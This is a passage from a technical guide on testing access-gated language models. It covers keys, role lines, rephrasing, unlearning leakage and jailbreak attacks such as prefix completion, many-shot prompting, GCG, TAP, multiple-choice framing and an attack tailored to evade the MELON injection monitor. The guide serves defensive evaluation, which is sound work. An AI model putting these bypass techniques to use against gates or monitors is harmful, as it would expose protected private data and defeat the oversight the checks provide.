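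When a system has several keys, a test can also try a key that belongs to someone else. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* has three roles (general, code and maths), each with its own key. The system scrambles the model's internal state just before the step that turns it into words, and only a valid key undoes the scrambling. In the running service, the model generates nothing when the key is missing. The test ran each role's prompts with each of the three keys and measured the share of replies that were useful and appropriate to the role. That share was between 0.91 and 0.96 with the matching key and at most 0.10 with another role's key.

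A 10% success rate with a colleague's key would be a serious leak for staff records. The numbers are also rough, because the evaluation used very small samples (20 prompts in each of its main task tests). It included no deliberate attacks, and the only wrong keys it tested were those of other roles.

A nearly correct key is less of a danger in K-OTG than in SudoLM, because ordinary code checks for the key token by token, and a key with one wrong token doesn't match. K-OTG may have a different weakness. Its training texts begin with the key, and the model is trained to predict the next token. If that includes the key's tokens, the model has learned to write keys, so a tester should let it generate from an empty prompt and search the output for them.

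*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* has the most thorough test of wrong keys. The key is a single token that exists only in the organisation's private vocabulary, and it must come first in the prompt. The routing network reads the model's internal state at that position, which nothing later in the prompt can affect because a language model reads from left to right. The developers could therefore test every possible input by trying all 128,259 tokens in the vocabulary, and only the real key selected the adapter with the private data. A further 3,922 prompts with damaged, look-alike or misplaced keys, jailbreak templates and other languages all went to the right adapter.

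Even with perfect routing, some information still leaks, because a wrong key leads to an adapter trained on the same documents with the names masked. In one test on court records, the attacker had to pick the right name out of 50 candidates, so blind guessing would succeed 2% of the time. With the smallest model, the attacker succeeded 29% of the time with the right key and 12% without it. Some of that 12% may come from clues in the surrounding text, so this test also needs a baseline for how often those clues alone reveal the name.

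### Roles written in the prompt

Many companies would rather assign permissions by job than hand out keys. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to control access this way for two invented companies with 20 roles each. In one company the chief executive supervises 19 people directly, and in the other the chief executive supervises staff through four department managers. A script inserts a line with the user's position before each question. Senior roles inherit the permissions of the people below them.

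For each training question, they made four examples. Two were requests the model should grant, one from the lowest role with permission and one from that role's boss. The other two were requests it should refuse, one from a real role without permission and one from a role that doesn't exist in the company. They trained some language models only to judge whether to grant access, and others to write the answer or a refusal. The test set had 500 rightful requests and 500 that the models should refuse. The table shows how often the models refused, as a range over six models and two kinds of data.

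| Who is asking | Models that only judge | Models that write the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A role from outside the company (100 requests) | 99.7–100% | 75.5–100% |
| A real role without permission (300) | 65.7–80.0% | 50.0–76.0% |
| A malformed role, such as "01.02" for "1.2" (100) | 31.5–52.5% | 40.3–66.8% |

Models easily refuse unfamiliar roles because they can do so whatever the question. Refusing a real role is harder because the model must have learned which role may see which answer, and it gets this wrong for a fifth to half of the requests. The models also let through about half of the malformed roles, which did not appear in training. An access system should not guess that "01.02" means "1.2", even though a person might read it that way.

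The headline accuracy also seems to leave out the malformed roles. The best score was 90.0%, from ModernBERT Large, a smaller model that only classifies text. Its published error rates give exactly that figure when counting only the 500 rightful requests and the 300 requests from real roles without permission. With the outsiders and the malformed roles included, the accuracy is about 87%.

How the company writes its roles matters too. When Almheiri and colleagues replaced numbers such as "1.2" with job titles, the share of unauthorised requests that got through fell from 26% to 19%, but the share of malformed roles the models caught also fell, from 51% to 27%. The choice depends on whether users can alter the role line, and titles are better if they can't.

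Half of the test questions were paraphrases of training questions, and the other half were new. All six language models were more accurate on the paraphrases, by 0.2 to 7.6 percentage points. This suggests that the models learned something about the training questions beyond their exact wording. It doesn't measure how much rephrasing lowers accuracy, because the test set has no training questions in their original wording.

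Almheiri and colleagues also tested users who lie about their role. They added 100 requests in which the user claimed to be the chief executive, typed in a fake position line or told the model to ignore the policy. One of the smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B, refused 70% of these on average across four datasets. After training with similar examples, it refused 87%. The average hides a lot of variation:

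| Dataset | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|
| Existing questions, flat company | 71% | 98% |
| Existing questions, company with departments | 69% | 70% |
| Invented questions, flat company | 89% | 96% |
| Invented questions, company with departments | 51% | 83% |

In one of the four cases the training had almost no effect. The test also used the same three kinds of lies as the training, so the 87% may not hold for a new kind. Even if it did, it would be too low for the invented company. An employee who claimed to be the head of personnel and asked the chatbot all 400 questions would get past the gate on about 52 of them.

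### Why a model cannot check a claim

Checking who someone is requires something that the real person has and an impostor lacks. Anyone can type "I am the head of personnel." If an impostor types exactly what the head of personnel would type, the model receives the same tokens and computes the same probabilities for its reply, so no amount of training can make it tell the two apart. Training can only make the model distrust all such claims, which helps if it receives the user's true role some other way. A key is harder to obtain than a sentence, but it has the same limit because it proves only that the user has the key.

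Chat models use special markers to show which text comes from the operator, the user or a tool, and which is the model's own reasoning. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models identify the source of text mainly by its style. They trained linear probes to tell which marker text stood under, then put text in the style of the model's reasoning under the user's marker. On average, the probes gave an 85% probability that it was the model's reasoning and 2% that it came from the user. A user can exploit a similar confusion with a fake position line, but hardly needs to in Almheiri and colleagues' design. Their script puts the real position line in the same message as the user's question, so both lines are plain text under the same marker.

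When the server inserts the role from the user's login, the user can no longer change the true role but can still add a false one next to it. The model has to follow the right line and correctly determine what that role may see. The 70% and 87% figures both come from this arrangement, as do the mistakes about real roles that lack permission.

The remaining step is for the server to act on the role itself. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, compared this with prompt instructions for agents, which are models that can use software tools such as a payment system. In 50 tasks, the user claimed higher permissions to reach a forbidden tool. With no guidance, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked a forbidden tool in 96% of the tasks. When the system prompt listed the permitted tools and banned all others, it still did so in 22%. When the server checked the agent's role and removed the forbidden tools before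 the model saw the list, the rate was zero for all three models in the study, because there were none left to pick. Uppala forced the models to choose a tool every time, which probably raised the 96% and 22% figures.

A server can't remove a fact from a model's weights as easily as it removes a tool from a list, but it can choose which adapter to attach before the model reads the question. K-OTG's documentation recommends that the service supply the role for the same reason. Locket, by He and colleagues, bases access on the customer's account, so customers have no secret to pass around. People can still share logins, but each login belongs to one person, and the company can cancel it without changing the model.

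## Testing rephrased questions

An employee at the invented company can test the gate just by rephrasing a question, without a key or a false job title. To refuse at the right moments, a model has to recognise both an unauthorised user and a question about gated knowledge. A missing key looks the same in every prompt, but people can ask about a salary in many ways, and the training examples contain only a few.

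Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025), in *sudoLLM*, measured how much this matters. (sudoLLM is a different system from Liu and colleagues' SudoLM.) In their setup, Alice is an expert who may ask about anything, and Bob is a layperson who should get refusals on medicine and law but normal answers on everything else. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, on 2,000 patient messages from an online consultation service, 2,000 questions from a legal forum and 2,000 trivia questions. Each question appeared twice, once with the reply for Alice and once with the reply for Bob, and the prompt named the current user.

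After this ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4o refused Bob on all 500 patient messages that Saha and colleagues had held back for testing, but on only 1% of the questions in MedQA, a multiple-choice set from doctors' board exams. GPT-4.1-mini refused him on 100% of the patient messages and 0% of the exam questions. With instructions alone, GPT-4o had refused him on 69.6% of the same exam questions, so fine-tuning made the gate much weaker on them.

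### Why a refusal attaches to wording

The patient messages are chatty and personal. Many greet the doctor and then describe a son's fever or a friend's accident. A MedQA question describes a stranger's case in clinical language and lists lettered answers. The training examples fit the rule "refuse Bob when a worried person asks for advice" as well as they fit the broader rule "refuse Bob on medicine". The trivia probably weakened the refusals further, because it taught the models to answer Bob's short factual questions, which exam questions resemble.

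The comparison changes more than the wording, though. Saha and colleagues sent the patient messages on their own but put three answered examples before each exam question. Their sample exam prompt also tells the model to give only the answer, and one of its three examples is about Islamic law. Any of these differences could have discouraged a refusal, and a tester would have to change them one at a time to find out which one did.

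Liu and colleagues' medical gate let through fewer than 1% of gated questions, but the test questions came from the same forum as the training questions. That result corresponds to the 100% on patient messages here and doesn't predict how the gate would do on an exam.

There are four common ways to reword a question without changing the fact it asks for. The examples below are from the invented company, where the gate was trained on the wording "What is Maria Okafor's salary?"

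| Change | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "How much does Maria Okafor get paid a year?" |
| Format | The same question with four salaries to choose from, or as a form with one blank field |
| Translation | "Wie viel verdient Maria Okafor im Jahr?" |
| Indirect reference | "What does the colleague from Porto who started in March 2019 earn?" |

An indirect question describes its subject without naming it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) uses such questions to check whether models know a subject or only remember a test question's wording. They suit a gate test because they leave out the names a model may have learned to refuse. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) warns that facts that seem gone when tested with one form of question may still be recoverable through related facts.

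The multiple-choice format can suppress refusals unrelated to gates. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, studied two 8-billion-parameter models with ordinary safety training. They used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When they removed the answer options, Llama 3.1 refused many of the questions. With the options in place it refused almost none, and its accuracy on the questions it had refused was about the same as on the others.

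The researchers then tracked the most likely next word through the network's layers. With open questions, the first word of a refusal became gradually more likely from about layer 11. With multiple choice, the probability of the right letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, while the refusal word's probability stayed near zero. This difference came from the instruction to answer with a letter, wherever it appeared in the prompt. Disabling the ten components that contributed most to the letter raised the refusal word's probability from under 1% to about 5%, so competition from the letter probably explains only part of the effect. The effect was also weaker in the other model, Qwen3.

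Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, found the same pattern across 14 models. On their Chinese questions, GPT-4o helped with 1.0% of harmful requests asked openly and 31.0% of the same requests posed as a choice between harmful options. Adding an option to refuse sharply lowered the rate for several of the stronger models.

### A remedy that rewrites every question

Saha and colleagues' remedy is to mark each question with a hidden sign of who sent it. The sign is a slight bias in the choice of words, and the system adds it in four steps:

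1. Divide the vocabulary. Everyone keeps the 500 most common English words. Saha and colleagues split the tokens of the next 499,500 words at random into two halves of about 20,670 tokens each, one for Alice and one for Bob.
2. Rewrite the question. A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, paraphrases every incoming question and avoids the other user's half of the vocabulary.
3. Fine-tune the large model. It sees Alice's version of each medical or legal question with an answer and Bob's version with a refusal. It sees both versions of each trivia question with an answer.
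4. Check the login. In use, the server identifies the user, has the small model rewrite the question in that user's style, and passes only the rewritten version to the large model.

The second step works by changing the scores (called logits) that the small model gives each possible next token *w* before it turns them into probabilities. When it writes for Bob, the score becomes

$$\ell_{\text{Bob}}(w) = \begin{cases} \ell(w) - 10 & \text{if } w \text{ is in Alice's half} \\ \ell(w) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

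Probabilities depend exponentially on these scores, so subtracting 10 makes a token at least *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, times less likely relative to the permitted ones. A person would hardly notice the result: in one of the paper's examples, "required" became "essential" in Alice's version and "necessary" in Bob's. Saha and colleagues chose 10 by hand so that a calculation using both word lists could identify the sender of each of 100 test questions with more than 80% probability.

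The table shows the share of Bob's questions that each model refused. He should get an answer only in the last row.

| Bob's questions | GPT-4o, ordinary fine-tuning | GPT-4o, rewritten questions | GPT-4.1-mini, ordinary fine-tuning | GPT-4.1-mini, rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient messages (as in training) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MedQA | 1.0% | 100% | 0% | 63.8% |
| MMLU, medicine | 18.4% | 100% | 0.6% | 56.6% |
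| Legal forum (as in training) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LegalBench, a set of legal tasks | 36.8% | 100% | 13.6% | 98.0% |
| MMLU, law | 48.2% | 99.8% | 0.6% | 87.2% |
| MMLU, maths | 0.2% | 2.8% | 0% | 7.6% |

GPT-4o's gate became almost perfect on question types that were not in its training data. GPT-4.1-mini still answered more than a third of Bob's medical exam questions and began to refuse some of his maths questions.

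Word choice alone may not explain the result. The prompt for the rewritten questions includes an instruction to refuse Bob's multiple-choice questions on medicine and law. The printed version of the ordinary prompt has no such instruction, but it is abridged. A fair comparison would give both models the same instructions.

Saha and colleagues report that the share of Alice's questions GPT-4o answered was 2.9 percentage points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. That average includes trivia and maths, where there was almost nothing to lose. On the six medical and legal sets, the drop was 3.8 points. Most of it came from LegalBench, where the share answered fell from 100% to 84.8%, so a lawyer would be refused on about one task in seven. When the models did answer, they were about as accurate as before, within 3 points of the original models on MMLU.

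### The jailbreak test

The second half of the paper tests an attack based on earlier research, which had found that whether a model refuses depends heavily on the first few words of its reply. A model that has already started to answer therefore tends to carry on. Saha and colleagues took the first 5 to 100 words of a real answer, presented them to the model as its own unfinished reply to Bob, and asked it to continue.

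When GPT-4o had only instructions, the attack succeeded 6.6% of the time with 5 words and 21.0% with 100. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, and at most 0.6% of the time after fine-tuning with rewritten questions. The reported 13-fold improvement is the smallest gain over instructions alone, a drop from 6.6% to 0.5%. GPT-4.1-mini improved much less. Even after fine-tuning with rewritten questions, the attack succeeded 44.2% of the time with 5 words and 23.3% with 100.

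These numbers cover one kind of attack, and the claim of resistance in the published version's abstract is likewise limited to "prefix-based" jailbreaks. The test used patient messages and legal forum questions, the two types the models were trained on, and did not combine the attack with an exam format. The attacker also needs the beginning of a genuine answer, and someone who has 100 words of it already has much of what the gate protects. The judge counted any continuation as a success, whether or not it was correct.

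When Saha and colleagues ran the attack with a 25-word opening, it succeeded 93.3% of the time with Alice's version of the question and 0.4% of the time with Bob's. The gate therefore depends on word choice, which acts as a key that the server writes into each question and the user never sees. Bob can't forge this key by imitating Alice's vocabulary, because the small model rewrites whatever he types. But anyone who can send text straight to the large model could forge it, and anyone using a stolen login gets the right style automatically.

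### Evidence from models trained to forget

More researchers have tested rewording on unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge. In an early study, *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) applied two unlearning methods to two open models. The resulting models scored under 20% on multiple-choice questions about biology and cybersecurity, where the originals had scored up to 71%. Doshi and Stickland then reworded the questions, translated them, or put five answered questions on another subject before them. In 10 of 12 cases, the most effective change was a translation or the five examples.

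Their largest increase, 1,750%, came from translating questions into Farsi, which mainly made the model answer more often. A version of Llama 3 that had unlearned cybersecurity got 1.0% of the questions right in English and 17.8% in Farsi. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options because the model mostly gave no usable answer. When it did answer, it was right 51.4% of the time in English and 46.8% in Farsi, about as often as before unlearning. Dividing the overall scores by these accuracies shows that it answered about 2% of the questions in English and 38% in Farsi.

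The highest recovered accuracy on the biology questions was 39.6%, for a model that had scored 69.6% before unlearning. Guessing would score 25%, so the model recovered (39.6 − 25)/(69.6 − 25), or 33%, of its original above-chance accuracy.

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, extended this to 174 combinations of language and script and 25 types of paraphrase, using material that included TOFU's invented authors. Their main measure is calculated like the recovered share, but from the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. One method, RMU, removed all the extra access in the language used for unlearning. It removed 91% when only the question was in another language, and 64% when the answer had to be in that language too. In each model's worst language, an average of 75% of the access remained.

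The effect of unlearning can depend on the alphabet a question is written in. Skow and colleagues made a model unlearn facts using Hindi questions in Latin letters. For one question about an author's genre, the probability of the right answer then fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001, but for the same question in the usual Hindi script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. Among English paraphrases, those that changed the modal verb, clause structure or sentence type left the most access to the facts. The right answer to one question had a probability of 0.827 when the question began with "Tell me" and 0.621 when it was asked as an ordinary question.

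Covering more wordings in training helps, but it also makes the output less coherent. Models that unlearned only in English still gave a complete correct answer 55% of the time across six languages. Unlearning in all six cut this to 14% but raised the share of gibberish from 3% to 17%.

Other results look contradictory. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tested four unlearning methods on 40 questions about two TOFU authors. Translating the questions into seven languages produced leaks only 2.95% of the time, but an answer counted as a leak only if enough of its words matched the reference answer. A correct answer in Japanese shares almost no words with an English one, so if the references were in English, the scoring alone could explain why German leaked most, at 10%, and Arabic, Hindi and Japanese not at all.

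In the English part of the study, another model generated prompts and reworked the ones that failed. According to an automatic judge, direct and hypothetical questions caused leaks 78% to 85% of the time, and multiple-choice questions 45% to 70%. Multiple choice had got past sudoLLM's ordinary gate almost every time on the MedQA exam questions. It was probably less effective here because it works against refusals, and these models had learned to give worse answers instead of refusing. The leak rates are uncertain because the judge counted any reply scoring above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 as a leak, and a person agreed with it on only seven of ten replies.

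Rewording can also make a leak less likely. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) tried to make models reproduce Twitter handles and email addresses. Paraphrasing the English prompt cut the number of leaks to between a quarter and a third of the original number. Recall of such details probably depends on the exact text around them, so the original wording belongs in every test.

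### What carries over to gates

Gating shares this weakness with unlearning, because a model trained not to answer one set of wordings may still answer others. The weakness is more serious for a gate, since unlearning is meant to remove the facts, while a gated model has to keep them for people with the key. A wording that gets past the gate can therefore draw out the full answer.

The leak rates don't carry over to gated models, because Skow and colleagues measured probabilities, and a gated model can refuse a question even when it assigns the right answer a high probability. An unlearned model also gives a mixture of true and false answers that a questioner can't easily tell apart, while a gated model refuses until a wording works, so one answer after nineteen refusals is probably the real one.

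Contrasting authorised and unauthorised users on the same question during training is not always enough to make a gate generalise. Saha and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuning included this contrast and still failed on exams.

### A procedure

For the invented company, 20 wordings per fact are a reasonable start, for example the original, nine paraphrases, four changes of format, four translations and two indirect references. With 400 facts, that makes 8,000 prompts, which a program can send and score in an afternoon.

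A language model can write the paraphrases. The instructions in *SAUL* (2026), a study of unlearning, are a good template. They require the same meaning and correct answer, a different sentence structure and no more than three consecutive words from the original. They also require the same type of question, but a gate test should break this rule for some paraphrases, since switching from a question to a request raised access in Skow and colleagues' example. The translations should cover the languages that employees speak and at least one language in another script, and each should ask for the answer in its own language. It is also worth repeating some prompts after a few public questions with their answers.

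The tester then has to check that each reworded question still asks for the same fact. The usual method compares embeddings, which are numerical representations of the two texts, and can miss rewording that damages the question. In Saha and colleagues' trials with plain paraphrasing, questions reworded by two of the small models had almost the same similarity to the originals, 0.881 and 0.885. But a strong model correctly answered only 79.8% of the first model's questions, compared with 85.4% of the second's and 89.2% of the originals.

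With a gate, the tester can check the rewording better by also asking every reworded question with the key. If the key holder gets 95% right in the original wording and 60% in Hindi, the translation is poor or the model can't give these facts in Hindi. Either way, 60% is the ceiling when calculating the recovered share for the Hindi questions. The tester can also translate questions back and compare them with the originals, as Gupta and colleagues did. A person should read a sample of all the reworded questions, and any leak counts even if the rewording is clumsy.

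The results need two figures, the average over all wordings and the share of facts that leaked under at least one wording, because the average doesn't show how many facts leaked. Suppose 160 of the 8,000 prompts produce the right answer, so the average is 2%. If eight facts leak under all 20 wordings, the second figure is also 2%, and the company can retrain the gate on those eight. If 160 facts each leak under one wording, the second figure is 40%, and an employee who tried all 20 wordings would get 160 of the 400 facts.

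The floor model must be tested on the same 20 wordings, because each wording is another chance to guess the answer. Guessing distorts the results most on multiple-choice questions, where a single guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Asking the question four times with the options in a different order, and counting a leak only if the model picks the right answer every time, cuts the chance that independent guesses count as a leak to 1 in 256.

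If nothing leaks, the 3/*n* rule applies to the number of wordings. When twenty wordings all fail, up to about 15% of similar ones could still succeed, however many facts the tester tried with each. Getting this limit below 5% takes about 60 wordings. Testing 60 wordings on a random 100 facts needs 6,000 prompts, fewer than the original plan, and is the better choice when the main worry is a wording that nobody has thought of. Using a program to search for such wordings is a stronger attack and belongs with the jailbreaks.

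## Testing role-play and other jailbreak prompts

A rephrased question still asks openly for the fact, while a jailbreak adds something to the prompt that makes a refusal less likely, such as a story, a long run of examples or a string of odd tokens that a program found by trial and error. At the invented company, an employee might ask the chatbot to write a scene in which a payroll clerk reads out everyone's salary.

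### Why a trained refusal gives way

Chat models are trained in stages whose goals can conflict. In the longest stage, a model learns to continue text plausibly. Later it learns to follow instructions and, from far fewer examples, to refuse some requests. In the payroll scene, a plausible continuation and a helpful reply would both contain a salary, so only the refusal training discourages the model from giving one. That training mostly used plain questions, and it has the least effect on prompts that look nothing like them.

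Long runs of examples work because language models pick up patterns from the prompt. After 50 questions about staff, each with a direct answer, the most plausible reply to the 51st is another direct answer. The attacker can make these up, since the examples only have to set the pattern.

Automated search works because the model refuses only with some probability, which the wording of a prompt can change. The huge number of possible strings makes a key impossible to guess, but it helps an attacker searching for a jailbreak, because any string that tips the model towards answering will do. The attacker can also improve a string gradually. If a change raises the chance of an answer from 1% to 3%, the attacker can keep it and try further changes, whereas a wrong key gives no hint of how close it was.

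Often an attacker only has to get the model to agree in the first few words of its reply, as in Saha and colleagues' attack on sudoLLM. Refusals in training nearly always start with the first word, so the model has seen few replies that begin by agreeing and then decline.

This weakness depends on how developers train the refusal. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) found this in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, where they used two methods to teach five reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, to resist jailbreaks. Output training (BCT) teaches a model to respond to a disguised request with the same thinking and reply that it gives to the plain request. Activation training (ACT) teaches the model to match its hidden activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, to those for the plain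 request at the last few tokens before it starts to write.

Shah and colleagues then gave the trained models jailbreak prompts along with reasoning, copied from an untrained model, that ended in a decision to comply. The ACT models refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the BCT models often complied. One ACT model refused all 82 prompts even when the researchers also wrote the first sentence of a compliant answer for it.

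### Four families of attack

The evaluation of Locket by He and colleagues used four attacks, which differ in what they vary and what the attacker must have.

| Attack | What it varies | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Many-shot | The number of example questions with answers in front of the real question | Prompts only |
| GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) | A short string after the question, changed piece by piece until an agreeing opening becomes likely | The weights of the target or of a similar model |
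| TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) | The wording and framing of the whole request | Prompts and replies, plus a second model that writes variants and drops the weak ones |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | The strategy behind the wording | Prompts and replies, plus a second model that keeps a library of strategies that worked |

GCG needs the model's weights because it calculates how each possible change to the string would affect the reply. The resulting strings often look like gibberish. TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo produce readable text, which often uses role-play, among other framings.

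### How Locket locks a feature

Locket keeps the base model frozen and has a separate refusal adapter for each feature for sale. The main tests used four features: maths, SQL database queries, summarising and general knowledge. A customer who has paid only for maths therefore gets a model with the refusal adapters for the other three features.

He and colleagues train each adapter with two losses. One preserves ordinary ability. On general chat text it penalises any difference between the probabilities of the model with the adapter and those of the frozen model. The other loss teaches the refusal and prepares it for attack. For a locked question *x*, with a fixed refusal *c* and the correct answer *r*, it is

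$$\mathcal{L}(c, r; \delta) = -\log \pi(c \mid x, \delta) - \log\big(1 - \pi(r \mid x, \delta)\big)$$

where π is the probability that the model gives a reply and δ is a disturbance, a set of numbers that the training program adds to the hidden activations. The loss is small when the refusal is likely and the answer unlikely. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Attack. The program swaps *c* and *r* in the formula and searches, in 16 small steps, for the disturbance that does most to bring out the answer. A fixed budget limits how large the disturbance can be.
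2. Defend. With that disturbance in place, the program adjusts the adapter so that the model refuses anyway.

Suppose the model refuses a maths problem with probability 0.9 and gives the answer with probability 0.01. The loss is 0.12, so ordinary training would change the model little. If the worst disturbance changes these probabilities to 0.2 and 0.5, the loss rises to 2.3, and the adapter is trained on that case.

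Latent adversarial training teaches a model to refuse even under the worst disturbance to its activations within a size limit. A prompt can affect the reply only by changing the activations, so the model should also refuse many prompts that nobody thought to include in training. But the training covers disturbances only at the input layer and four of the hidden layers, and a prompt may shift the activations by more than the limit.

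A customer with three locked features needs the sum of three adapters. Each adapter makes the model more likely to refuse, and their combined effect is so strong that the model replies to everything with an apology. He and colleagues tried eight standard ways of merging adapters on DeepSeek-7B-Math. Seven of them reduced the score on the unlocked feature to zero or nearly zero. The eighth preserved that score but left the locked features mostly usable.

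Their solution is to limit the strength of the merged adapter. They measure the strength of an adapter in each layer by its spectral norm, the most that its table of weight changes can stretch any input. If Δ*W* is the sum of the adapters Δ*W<sub>i</sub>* in a layer, the limit and the rescaling are

$$\text{limit} = \tau \cdot \max_i \lVert \Delta W_i \rVert, \qquad \Delta W \leftarrow \Delta W \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\text{limit}}{\lVert \Delta W \rVert}\right)$$

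The merged adapter is therefore never stronger than the strongest single adapter. He and colleagues set τ between 0.45 and 0.9, separately for each combination of features. They chose it using 100 examples from each test set, which may slightly inflate the results.

When the limit applies, it also weakens the part of each adapter that is specific to its feature. Suppose three adapters each have strength 1 and all push in the same direction, for a total of 3. With τ at 0.75, the program shrinks everything to a quarter. The common push towards refusing is still 0.75, but the part of the maths adapter that is specific to maths also shrinks to a quarter. This may be why locks began to leak when He and colleagues added more features. With six locked, DeepSeek-7B-Math answered 9% of law questions correctly without any jailbreak, compared with 35% when law was unlocked, and 12% of history questions,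 compared with 54%. With all eight locked, the leaks disappeared, so the number of features is not the only cause. He and colleagues blame the overlap between the added subjects, which all come from the same exam.

Attaching an adapter takes about a second per login and doesn't slow the model's replies. Each adapter has less than 2% as many parameters as the model.

### What the attacks achieved

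He and colleagues compared Locket with a password-locked model that they trained using the method of Greenblatt and colleagues, except that their model refused without the password instead of giving a weak answer. On plain maths questions, DeepSeek-7B-Math gave no correct answers under either lock. Simple framing tricks also failed against both, and He and colleagues left them out of their results table. They then ran the four attacks on 1,000 questions from each feature. The ranges in the table cover nine locks: four features on each of two models, and SQL on a third.

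| Attack | Password lock, maths | Locket, maths | Password lock, all nine | Locket, all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot | 57% | 0% | 12–92% | 0–2% |
| GCG | 87% | 1% | 25–87% | 1–3% |
| TAP | 91% | 2% | 55–94% | 2–3% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 95% | 5% | 68–97% | 3–5% |

Trying only a few hand-written stories can miss serious weaknesses in a password lock. Such a test would have passed one lock that AutoDAN-Turbo broke 95% of the time. Using only one automated attack can also miss weaknesses. For the lock on general knowledge in Llama 3, 12% of many-shot prompts succeeded, compared with 68% of AutoDAN-Turbo's prompts.

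The gap between Locket and the password lock is too large to be a measurement error, but the percentages come from keyword matching, which doesn't check whether an answer is right. Since the unlocked model solves only 40% of these maths problems, a 95% success rate would give the attacker right answers to about 38% of them at best. For Locket, keyword matching could instead understate the attack's success. Its training used one fixed refusal that begins with "Sorry", and a reply that apologised and then solved the problem would count as a refusal.

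The comparison doesn't show which part of Locket stopped the attacks. The password-locked model had only ordinary fine-tuning, while Locket had both latent adversarial training and adapters chosen by the server. The adversarial training probably stopped the jailbreaks, because the server has already attached the adapter by the time the attacker talks to the model. He et al. consider adding adversarial training to a password lock but reject it for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks: users could share the password, and every new feature would need more fine-tuning.

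They also attacked only models with one locked feature. They argue that this is a fair test of the worst case, because a prompt that gets past a lock will also work when other locks are present. But merging shrinks each adapter, so a lock could be weaker when merged with others than alone. Most customers would have several features locked, so a test should attack those combinations.

Finally, Locket locked skills, not private facts. A maths problem has to appear in the prompt in some form, however elaborate the story around it, so the adapter always has something to recognise. A question about a salary can be a few words long and may look like a permitted question about someone's office number. SudoLM's gate on invented authors, which had to tell similar names apart, leaked more than its medical gate. Locket's 5% may therefore be too optimistic for private facts. Even if the same rate applied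 to the invented company, it would mean 20 of the 400 staff facts.

### Attacks that fit the defence

He and colleagues call their strongest attacker adaptive because the searches run against an exact copy of the locked model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that attackers should also adapt their method to the defence's design and use a lot of computing power. By that standard, Locket has had a fairly mild test.

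The appendix to the Locket paper gives the attack budgets. GCG ran for 125 rounds with 64 candidate strings in each, or 8,000 candidates per question. Nasr and colleagues give the usual budget as 500 rounds of 512 candidates, or 256,000, which is 32 times as many. The many-shot attack used at most eight examples, although the method was designed for prompts with far more examples. AutoDAN-Turbo had one warm-up run and one further run.

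For TAP, the number of attempts matters less than the model that writes the prompts. The settings allow at most 140 candidate prompts per question if the search starts from one prompt. Nasr and colleagues ran a similar search with up to 800 queries and found that it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. But they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the prompts, while the Locket test used Vicuna, a much weaker model with 13 billion parameters. As newer models get better at writing attacks each year, an evaluation that keeps using an old one increasingly underestimates the threat.

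None of the four attacks exploited Locket's design. GCG, for example, tried to make the model begin its reply with a generic agreement to solve the problem. An attacker who knew the design would look for maths that the adapter doesn't recognise as maths, perhaps inside a task that the customer has paid for.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Their attacks repeatedly propose prompts, score the replies and use the best prompts to write the next batch. In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacking model also learns from its results. It had 32 sessions of five attempts for each target and could read the methods section of the paper that described the defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

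Attacks on MELON, a defence against instructions hidden in the documents that a model reads, succeeded more often when they drew on knowledge of its design. MELON runs the model twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless task the second time, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same action both times. A search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this design. With a full description of MELON, the search found instructions that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

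These results don't predict how Locket would do. None of the 12 defences is a knowledge gate, and Nasr and colleagues tested ten of them against hidden instructions. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, defend against jailbreaks. RPO adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, and attacks on it succeeded 98% of the time. One of them presented the request as notes for a spy thriller. Circuit Breakers retrains the model's activations, and attacks on it succeeded every time.

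Locket has an advantage over most of these defences because its training searches for worst-case disturbances to the model's activations. Nasr and colleagues point out that training image classifiers on a fixed set of attacks never made them robust, whereas searching for the worst case during training did, at least against the kind of attack that the search covered. How well Locket's search over activations covers real prompts is an open question, which an attack built for Locket would help to answer.

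Shah and colleagues compared fixed and adapted attacks on the same defended models. The fixed attacks were ready-made jailbreak prompts. For the adapted attacks, they trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model to attack each defended model. Each attacking model had 40 attempts at each harmful request, and the attack counted as successful if any attempt worked.

| Model | ACT, fixed | ACT, adapted | BCT, fixed | BCT, adapted |
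|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.5% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 18.4% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.4% | 14% | 51.0% | 36% |
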